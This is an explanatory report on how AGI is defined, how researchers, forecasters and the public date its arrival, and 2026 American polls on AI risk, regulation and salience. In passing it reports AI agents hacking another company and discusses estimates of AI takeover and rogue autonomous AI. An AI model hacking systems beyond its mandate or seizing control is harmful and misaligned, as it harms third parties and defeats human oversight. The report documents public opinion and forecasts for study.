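# Public perception of AGI timelines, and why some researchers and commentators remain unalarmed

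## What do AGI, timelines and alarm mean here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several rivals are trying to build one. People disagree about when they will succeed and how good or bad the result would be.

For a long time that argument went on mostly among researchers. It reached a wider public in 2023, when OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and prominent AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the risks. It intensified again in the autumn of 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, begins by remarking that for weeks hardly a day had passed without some industry expert warning about the dangers of AI. Many people have heard such warnings and remain calm, including some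 who know the field very well. Understanding either reaction requires a few terms, most of which are harder to define than they seem.

The phrase "most or all cognitive tasks" leaves open which tasks, at what level of skill and at what price. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains, which is close to the wording in OpenAI's charter. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments), sets a higher bar. In its post *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a system counts as AGI only if it is on the market, costs no more than five times as much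 to run as the equivalent human labour, and beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote to the same post uses a different test, which compares the system with the top human performance, so the definition can vary even within one organisation.

In October 2026, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers using a lenient definition of AGI, a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the survey, 22.3% said AGI in this sense already exists, though the percentage is rough because the sample was small. A respondent could easily think the chatbots of 2026 meet this definition, but could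 hardly think they meet the Forecasting Research Institute's.

Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Only 5.9% of the Cybernews respondents thought it already exists.

### How far the definition moves the date

The wording of a question can shift AI researchers' forecasts by decades. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the fourth survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents gave a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would arrive by 2042, as Portfolio reports. In response to other questions, about when every occupation would become automatable, the 50% point was 2098.

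That is a gap of 56 years, where we might expect almost none. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every job. Grace and her colleagues do not know why the gap is so wide, but suggest that it is partly due to different definitions and question formats.

The same puzzle was more pronounced in the previous round, for which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. In the journal version of their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 50% point is 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the automation of all occupations, both assuming that science continues undisrupted. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Deployment could take time, but it can't fully explain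 the gap, because the question was about when occupations *could* be automated, not when employers would automate them. Perhaps people picture something different when they read "every occupation" than when they read "every task".

A newspaper could therefore cite the same survey for the headline "AI researchers expect machines to outdo us by 2042" or "AI researchers give human jobs until 2098". Sarma and colleagues note that how a question is asked can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

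### What the forecasters say

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive. A full estimate spreads probability over many years, but people usually state only the median, the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. Someone with a median of 2040 thinks AGI is about as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never, so they aren't predicting that it will arrive in that particular year.

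Careful forecasters also specify which event they are forecasting. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists half a dozen possible end points, from the first system with some given capability, through the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events, to the death of everyone. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has its own milestones. In its August 2026 update, the group explained that "AGI" on its charts of past forecasts means Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group's November update, focuses on an earlier milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company reaches when it would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on a team of the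 world's best human researchers with no AI. This milestone matters to the group because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up the research further.

The table also includes Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts.

| Forecasters | What they are dating | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
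| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Researchers in the fourth AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 |
| The same survey, other wording | Every occupation automatable | 50% by 2098 |
| Metaculus, as Sarma and colleagues summarise it | "Weak" and "strong" AGI under the site's own criteria | About five years from 2025 |
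| AI Futures Project, November 2026, in Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| The same update | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |

The rows differ partly because the forecasters answered different questions. The AI Futures Project forecasts what happens if nobody slows AI development down. Its members admitted in August that they had been unclear about this, with some of them assuming one thing while the group's documentation implied another, and they settled on forecasts "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists for unconditional forecasts. A panellist who agrees with the AI Futures Project on every technical question should therefore still give a later date if they expect governments to slow AI down.

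The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave their dates in December 2024, before any of the models of 2025 and 2026 were released. The 50% point for high-level machine intelligence had already moved from 2061 in the first round to 2042 in the fourth. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. The sample probably underrepresents staff of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, because those companies publish less and less. Grace answers common doubts about the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

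The November forecast has the opposite weakness, because it is very recent and relies heavily on one document. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the direction is right but gives the milestone a somewhat lower than 50% chance of arriving in 2027. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam rejects the whole approach, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing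 far shorter pieces of real work than such forecasts imply.

The Metaculus figure is rounded and combines two questions. It also comes from a review whose authors disclose that language models wrote the first draft, with people directing and checking the work. The figure is good enough to show that the site's forecasters give much earlier dates than the expert panel, but not to support much else.

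Clearer definitions would make the dispute between AGI forecasts of 2027 and 2050 easier to see, but would not resolve it. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### Reading a conditional median

The panel's "2050" is easy to misread. It is a conditional median: the middle year *on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100 at all*. Take one person who gives that an 80% chance and whose median, if it does happen, is 2050. Half of the 80% falls in the years up to 2050, so this person's chance of AGI by 2050 is

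0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or 40%.

So someone who reports a date of 2050 in this form thinks AGI will probably not have arrived by then. The expert panel also gave quartiles, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming arrival before 2100. The same multiplication turns these into 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional probability therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if it rises evenly over those years. Readers who take "2050" in a headline to mean "as likely as not by then" are about seven years too early.

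With a panel there is another catch, because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians and may belong to different people. Imagine a panel of three:

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it comes before 2100 | By 2050, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Yasmin | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Zoe | 95% | 90% | about 86% |

The median answer in the first column is 80%. The median in the next column is 50%, which means the panel's median year is 2050. Multiplying the two gives 40%, but nobody on the panel holds a view close to that, and the median overall view is Yasmin's 15%. Real panels are larger and their answers are presumably less unusual, so 40% is a fair but rough figure for the experts' view of 2050.

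### From dates to alarm

People fear the existential risk from AGI, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally irreversible catastrophe, rather than its arrival date alone. In the AI Impacts survey that Portfolio describes, the question about the worst outcomes covers both extinction and a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power, so a respondent can give a high probability while expecting everyone to survive.

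P(doom) is slang for the probability someone assigns to an existential catastrophe caused by AI. It began as shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, an online community long interested in AI risk, and spread in 2023 after the release of GPT-4. People constantly quote these numbers, often without saying what counts as doom, by when, or whether the figure assumes that somebody builds AGI. Those details can change the number considerably. In 2023, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend), gave two estimates that could each be called his P(doom). He put about 20% on an AI takeover, and about 50% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future, one way or another, within ten years of building powerful AI.

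In this report, alarm means thinking that AGI may come soon, that it may be catastrophic, and that people should act now. Someone who rejects any one of these judgements is unalarmed. The unalarmed therefore include both a researcher who thinks AGI is eighty years away and an engineer who expects it in 2028 and looks forward to it.

The chance that AGI arrives by 2035 and leads to catastrophe is the product of the first two judgements: the chance that it arrives by then, and the chance of catastrophe if it does. Suppose Anna gives AGI by 2035 a 5% chance, and catastrophe a 20% chance if that happens. Ben gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance, and catastrophe a 2% chance if that happens. Both then put the combined chance at 1%.

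Anna: 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

Ben: 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01

Anna and Ben both arrive at 1%, so a pollster who asked only for that number would group them together, even though they disagree about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it would be. Anna thinks the talk of imminent AGI is mostly hype, but AGI itself would scare her. Ben expects it within the decade and thinks it will very probably be fine.

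Anna and Ben would react differently to the same news. If a lab builds an undisputed AGI in 2031, Anna's estimate of the risk rises from 1% to 20%, while Ben's rises only to 2%. If instead researchers find that the known alignment methods break down in very capable systems, and both raise the chance of catastrophe given AGI to 40%, Anna's estimate rises only to 2%, while Ben's rises to 20%. So it matters which warning each of them hears, because Ben already thinks AGI is close, and Anna sees the difficulty of alignment as a problem for the distant future.

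Whether a 1% chance of human extinction is a reason to act is a separate question that multiplication can't settle. One person may find that chance intolerable and want strict controls immediately. Another may accept the estimate but object that the proposed controls wouldn't lower the risk, or would do too much harm by delaying medicines. Sarma and colleagues note more generally that two decision-makers can accept identical forecasts and still disagree about values, which options are feasible, or how much risk to bear.

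The November update shows that moving from a timeline to alarm depends on other premises. Lifland and colleagues call it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027. Their argument also assumes that the companies are not on track to align such a system and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it. A reader could accept the date, reject both assumptions and see no case for a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks the 2027 date is more likely wrong than right but is still alarmed, because he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it did arrive that year, and he does not think the chance is small enough to ignore.

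## When does the public expect AGI to arrive?

Members of the public disagree about the date even more than researchers do. In autumn 2025, about half of American adults in one poll said AI as good as skilled human experts would exist within two years. A year earlier, 72% of Swedes in another survey said AI would never do every kind of job as well as people. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the two countries, but much of it is probably because the surveys asked different questions.

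### The American polls

*High-level machine intelligence*, published in 2019 by the AI policy research centre GovAI, reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Respondents read a definition of high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do nearly all of today's economically valuable jobs better than a typical person. Their median estimates of the probability that someone would build it were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

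AI researchers gave much later dates at the time. In the first AI Impacts survey, they put the chance at 50% by 2061. GovAI pooled the public's answers by the same method and got 2026, 35 years earlier. The researchers have since moved their date to 2042, a little over half of the way to the date the public gave in 2018. Many members of the public seem to have been guessing, though. The middle half of respondents put the chance by 2028 between 30% and 70%, about what we'd expect from people who have never considered the question and pick a number near the middle.

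In March 2023, the British firm Public First polled 2,052 American adults online, during the same two weeks that OpenAI released GPT-4. Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023) report the results inconsistently in *What does the public think about AI?* In their summary, the average respondent expects human-level AGI between 2023 and 2029, and 28% think it already exists. In the main text, the median estimate is 2030–2039, and 21% think it already exists.

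Perhaps the summary leaves out people with no opinion, while the main text counts them and puts them after the latest date. If a quarter of the sample had no opinion, excluding them would raise 21% to 28% and make the median date earlier. The same report gives two figures, 19% and 26%, for people who see at least a 10% chance of extinction from AI, and the higher one explicitly covers only those who expressed an opinion. Even if this guess is wrong, "some time before 2040" is still a safe reading of the poll.

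*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which American adults could say that a milestone had already happened, enter the number of years until it would happen, or say that it would never happen. Excluding people who answered "never", the median estimate for the first AGI was two years.

The autumn 2025 poll comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong regulation of advanced AI. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm interviewed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October and asked, "When do you think the following will be developed?" The eight possible answers ran from "already exists" through ranges of years to "never" and "not sure". The two items were "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range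 of tasks, and "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five.

### Two surveys with later dates

Swedes gave very different answers. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey sent to a random sample of 4,046 adults, 1,026 of whom replied between June and October 2024. The survey first asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans, and only people who said yes were asked when. About 72% said it would never happen, and about 13% expected it within ten years.

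The Swedish median also depends heavily on how the pollster treats people who answered "never". It is "never" if they are included, but 11 to 15 years, or roughly the late 2030s, if they are excluded, which is how the American survey of 2023 handled such answers.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public, experts and superforecasters when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median member of the public gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2037, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2028 for the median superforecaster.

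Of the three groups, the public gives the latest date on this question, which is hard to reconcile with the American polls. The expert-level AI that Bryson Gillette described can write the software that runs critical infrastructure and carry out scientific research projects from start to finish. Such a system could surely complete a day's programming four times out of five, so if it arrives by 2027, the eight-hour milestone must too.

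Different people answered the two surveys, so nobody has necessarily contradicted themselves. But if both samples resemble the wider public, many people would give an early date for AGI and a late date for something much easier.

### Why the answers clash

The surveys differ in what people had to do to answer, as well as in what they were dating.

| Survey | How people answered | What happened to "never" | Middle answer |
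|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2018 | A probability for each of three dates | No separate answer | 54% by 2028 |
| *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 2023 | A number of years | Offered, then left out of the median | 2 years, for "AGI" |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, 2024 | Whether, then when | One of two answers to the first question | Never |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | A range of years | One of eight answers | 49% within 2 years, for expert-level AI |
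| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | A year with a 50% chance | No figure in the published summary | 2037, for eight-hour software tasks |

An obvious explanation is that people have something modest in mind when they hear "AGI". When Public First asked what an AI would have to do to be as smart as a human, 47% chose holding a conversation, the most popular answer and something ChatGPT could already more or less do. In July 2026, YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* reported that 33% of 1,110 American adults thought AI already thinks better than the average person, and another 25% thought it about equal. Someone who takes AGI to mean "as clever as an ordinary person" could reasonably say it is here.

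Answers also depend on the label. The Americans who in 2023 expected AGI in two years expected both "human-level AI" and superintelligence in five, although most specialists would struggle to explain the difference between AGI and human-level AI. These answers make more sense if many respondents were unfamiliar with the abbreviation "AGI".

Loose definitions can't be the whole explanation, because Bryson Gillette gave people a long and demanding description and 49% still expected expert-level AI within two years. In a GovAI pilot in July 2017, Mechanical Turk workers gave forecasts for AI with the intelligence of an average human being, a looser standard than the one in the main survey. The median probability within ten years was 44% in the pilot and 54% in the main survey, the opposite of what we would expect if looser definitions produced earlier dates. (GovAI says the pilot used the AI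 Impacts researchers' definition, but the wording it quotes is much easier to satisfy.) The two samples differed, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that people may not pay much attention to the definition they are given.

#### Answers made up on the spot

Perhaps most people have no date in mind until a pollster asks for one, which would fit the contradictory answers within single polls. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes a poll in which 61% of Americans thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", while 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. These add up to 124%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 24% called both outcomes likely, which is an odd but not strictly impossible combination of beliefs.

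The Public First respondents' views were just as unclear. Only 54% thought AI could play chess at a human level, even though a computer had beaten the world champion a quarter of a century earlier. Yet when Dupont and colleagues asked them which animal was closest in intelligence to the most advanced AI, 29% chose a human adult, far more than chose a dog.

Another apparent contradiction in the Swedish survey is that more people expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected machines to match humans at all types of jobs (28%). The two results may be compatible, because "all types of jobs" includes plumbing and nursing, and a machine could conceivably outthink everyone without being able to do either. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that asking about jobs made respondents more sceptical, since AI researchers also give much later dates when asked with the same wording.

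The late dates are hard to reconcile with the public's short-term forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a task AI would be able to complete, at the same 80% success rate, by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the public's median forecast was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4. The public therefore expected task length to double in about eight months. Reaching 8 hours would require roughly 1.4 more doublings, which at that pace would take until about the end of 2027. The public's forecast of 2037 implies that progress then slows to one doubling every seven years or so.

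People probably answered the two questions separately, staying close to the current figure for the near forecast and relying on a general feeling about the future for the far one, although an expectation that AI progress would soon stall could also explain their answers. The near forecast was already too low before the survey closed, as METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. The experts' medians also imply some slowing, to a doubling every two and a half to three years.

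This means the public's predicted dates for AGI are probably easy to change, though not worthless. Someone might sincerely tell a pollster "two years" in the morning and just as sincerely say "not in my lifetime" at dinner.

#### Years and probabilities

Asking for a year may produce a different answer from asking for a probability. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested this in May 2024 in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, though they asked when AI will be able to feel and perceive the world from its own point of view, not when AGI will arrive. Some respondents gave a probability for a fixed date, and others gave a year for a fixed probability. Among the 825 American adults, those asked for a probability gave medians of 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. A straight line between those points reaches 50% in about 2078. Those asked for a year gave 2050 for a 50% probability.

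Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats when they fitted a full probability curve to each person's answers. The straight-line estimate, which shows a large difference, is cruder. People in the second format also couldn't answer "never", which may have made their dates earlier. The median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI will never have such experiences.

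Both formats, however, require people to think in probabilities. Pollsters often ask a simpler question, such as how many years from now it will happen. Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that when Americans were asked this about sentient AI in 2023, the median answer was five years, or about 2028. That is some 22 years earlier than the 2050 figure from a similar population a year later. The definitions differed, and the five-year figure leaves out people who said never, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a quick guess at a number of years produces much earlier dates than a question about probabilities. It would be cheap to settle this with an experiment that asked about AGI itself, putting one kind of question to a random half of a sample and the other kind to the rest.

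Survey estimates of small probabilities can depend heavily on the answer format. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an earlier survey by the institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in the form "1 in X". Few people would type 0.000007%, so someone who considers an event very remote may write 1% or 5% instead. This habit could have raised the probabilities the public gave in 2018 for AGI, although it can hardly explain a median of 54%.

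#### Who paid for the poll

The Future of Life Institute wants people to take advanced AI seriously, and its poll may have steered respondents towards early dates by making AGI feel close. Before the date question, respondents read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow it within months or even weeks. They had also rated long lists of benefits and risks.

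But the respondents don't seem to have accepted the most dramatic claim, that expert-level AI would lead quickly to superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette found that few of them believed it, and the Future of Life Institute's own figures put about three years between the two. Sponsorship may have shifted the result a little, but Americans had already given early dates in 2018 and 2023, in surveys by other organisations with different aims.

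### Age, knowledge and use of AI

The breakdowns mostly cover whether people expect AGI rather than when. In the 2025 poll, 79% of Americans aged 55 and over thought expert-level AI would be developed, compared with 72% of those aged 18 to 54. Fors Connolly and colleagues found that, among Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, older people tended to give somewhat earlier dates. The correlation was only −0.19, so age accounts for less than 4% of the variation. Age made no significant difference to the dates given for machines that match people at every job.

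Younger people may nevertheless be more impressed by the AI they already have. 360.ru's *Половина россиян признала искусственный интеллект умнее себя* reports that in a poll of 1,100 Russian adults by MWS AI, a company that sells AI, 64% of those aged 18 to 24 called AI smarter than themselves, compared with 44% of those over 65. In the United States, YouGov found that people who use AI a lot are more likely than others to rate it above humans at factual questions, complex reasoning and creativity. Neither poll covered when AGI might arrive, and people who are impressed by today's AI don't necessarily expect AGI soon.

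Knowledge of AI is less consistently related to expectations. When Bryson Gillette tested people on what current AI can do, 86% of high scorers expected expert-level AI to be developed, compared with 59% of low scorers. But 25% of people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert thought something would prevent it, compared with 12% of those with a basic understanding. In the 2018 survey, the 195 respondents with computer science or engineering degrees gave slightly lower probabilities than everyone else, including a 50% chance by 2028. Their forecast was still decades earlier than that of AI researchers at the time.

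### Since September 2026

The most recent polls don't show whether the warnings of autumn 2026 have changed when people expect AGI, because they didn't cover timing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the results of a survey of 2,051 American adults, conducted between 16 and 18 September, on harm, jobs and how fast development should go. YouGov came closer on 21 November with *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026), which asked whether AI will solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't, but not when.

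## How worried is the public, and how much does the worry weigh?

In the autumn of 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI might threaten humanity, but voters ranked AI below many other issues. The share who say they are worried depends on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that two weeks later, only 33% saw a "high risk" that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction.

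The same people could give both results. Someone who gives extinction a 2% chance might well be concerned about it but would be unlikely to call it a high risk. Quinnipiac also asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, so people could say they were worried without thinking the threat was likely. The strongest answers in the two polls are much closer together, with 38% very concerned and 33% seeing a high risk.

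*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll from September in which about two-thirds of adults saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. "Terrified" overstates this, because people can see a moderate chance of disaster without worrying much about it.

Other pollsters asked who might do the harm and how fast AI should develop. CBS News and YouGov ran one such poll. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports on one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

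| Poll | Dates and sample | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Whether they worry that AI will harm people on its own, and that people will use it to harm others | Most worry about both, and more about misuse |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | 17–20 September, 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
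| Politico, in Landymore | September, over 2,000 adults | How likely it is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds at least "moderate", including 17% "almost certain" |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September, adults nationwide | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |
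| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | How high the risk of human extinction is from the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | October, adults nationwide | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The polls also differ in how they find people. Ipsos drew the ABC sample from a panel that it recruits at random, whereas YouGov interviews people who have signed up to its own panel. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves out polls that use panels anyone can join. It cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, whereas the research organisation Pew got 3% from a random panel. Careless or joking answers most distort estimates of small, extreme groups, so if Politico's pollster used an open panel, its 17% is less reliable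 than its two-thirds.

### Rogue systems or bad people?

Quinnipiac's survival question doesn't specify how AI would threaten anyone. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between two threats, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73% are therefore probably thinking of a terrorist or a hostile government using AI. Researchers who warn about misaligned AI are usually more afraid of the AI system itself.

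The CBS respondents could say they worried about both misuse and rogue AI, and most did. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, though few people would probably call that unimportant.

ABC's respondents rated extinction alongside four other dangers. About 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of AI eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54% of greater economic inequality. Extinction had the lowest figure of the five. Rating the dangers together may have lowered its figure, because people who had just called hacking a high risk could compare extinction with something that had already happened. OpenAI had revealed over the summer that its agents had hacked another company.

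Democrats and Republicans are closer on AI than on most issues, but the gap varies between polls. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports an even wider gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI "very serious" in a poll on 18–21 September. Perhaps Republicans worry about many of the same things but less intensely, although the three questions differ too much to be sure.

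### Slowing down or stopping?

Support for slowing AI development is broad. Support for stopping it ranges from "very few" in the CBS poll to 30% in Quinnipiac's and 48% in Politico's.

Part of the reason is that "stop" can mean different things. CBS asked about stopping AI completely. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, which might take a year or never happen. In Politico's, 48% agreed that AI is now advanced enough to justify an outright pause in development.

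The choice of answers also affects the results. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose slowing down. As Landymore describes the Politico poll, the main alternative to a pause was to continue building powerful AI for its benefits. People who wanted slower progress had to choose between the two, and some presumably chose the pause. That could explain why Politico's figure falls between the 30% who wanted to stop in the Quinnipiac poll and the 77% who wanted to stop or slow down.

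People also favour rules when the pollster mentions a drawback. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of the rest of the world, they chose safety by 73% to 23%.

But most of the CBS respondents also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A country can slow down and still stay ahead only if its lead is large enough or its rival slows down too, but people can tell a pollster they want both without having to choose.

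### Good or bad overall?

Answers to broader questions about whether AI is good or bad also depend on the options offered, especially on whether there is a middle one. The table adds Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two polls with long-running or repeated questions, and a Pew poll that Roser cites.

| Poll in 2026 | Negative | Middle | Positive |
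|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June: more concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May: more harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July: impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September: more harm or more good in daily life | 53% | Not offered | 34% |
| ABC News, October: good or bad for society | 57% | Not offered | 42% |

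Roser concludes that more Americans are negative than positive however the pollster asks, and these figures support his conclusion. The ratio of negative to positive answers varies, from more than four to one in the Gallup poll to less than one and a half to one in ABC's.

In the two polls without a middle answer, the negative share is 14 to 18 points higher than in Gallup's, and the positive share is 25 to 33 points higher. If the samples and questions were otherwise alike, people in the middle would lean towards "good" by nearly two to one. The questions differ, so this is only a rough guide, but a large group of Americans seems to have mixed and mildly favourable feelings about AI that headlines about concern leave out.

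### What changed, and when

Only polls that repeat the same question can show whether people have become more worried, and most of the change in those polls came before September. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026, close to its 2023 level.

Young adults are the exception. Among people aged 18 to 29, the figure rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. If they make up about a fifth of adults, the figure for older adults must have fallen by around five points for the total to stay level.

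Pew's trend covers a longer period. Roser calculates that people more concerned than excited outnumbered those more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and more than five to one in 2026, though Pew changed the introduction to its question in between. Pew published the latest result on 16 September 2026, when the warnings were getting wide news coverage, but it had interviewed people in June.

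Annenberg surveyed mostly the same people twice in 2026, in February–March and June–July. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it rose from 65% to 68%. Both changes could be sampling error. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, which was far too much to be chance.

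The September warnings seem to have changed these general attitudes little. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the series began in March. The margin of error is about 3 points for each poll and about 4 for the difference between them, so the rise may not be real. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share answering "more harm than good" was 55% in March and 53% at the end of September.

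These questions could easily miss a new fear, though. Quinnipiac asked about AI in people's day-to-day lives, and Reuters/Ipsos asked about the effect it is having now. Someone who became convinced in September that AI might kill everyone in 2030 could truthfully give the same answers as before, because AI still helps them with everyday tasks. A repeated question about extinction would better test the effect of the autumn's warnings.

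### How much the worry weighs

People can sincerely tell a pollster that they are worried about something they rarely think about. Pollsters use "salience" to mean how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, and AI's salience has been low. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes figures from the Democratic pollster David Shor, published after an Anthropic researcher's resignation brought the warnings to a mass audience. Shor found that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival, and 80% expected widespread job losses within five to ten years. Yet AI ranked 22nd out of 39 issues in importance.

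Shor also said that the salience of AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. The year's rise could have been small, though, and AI still ranked just below the middle of the list. But it was roughly tied with crime, which politicians don't ignore. Mowshowitz, who wants much stronger action on AI, thinks its salience is still low and expects a political upheaval when that changes.

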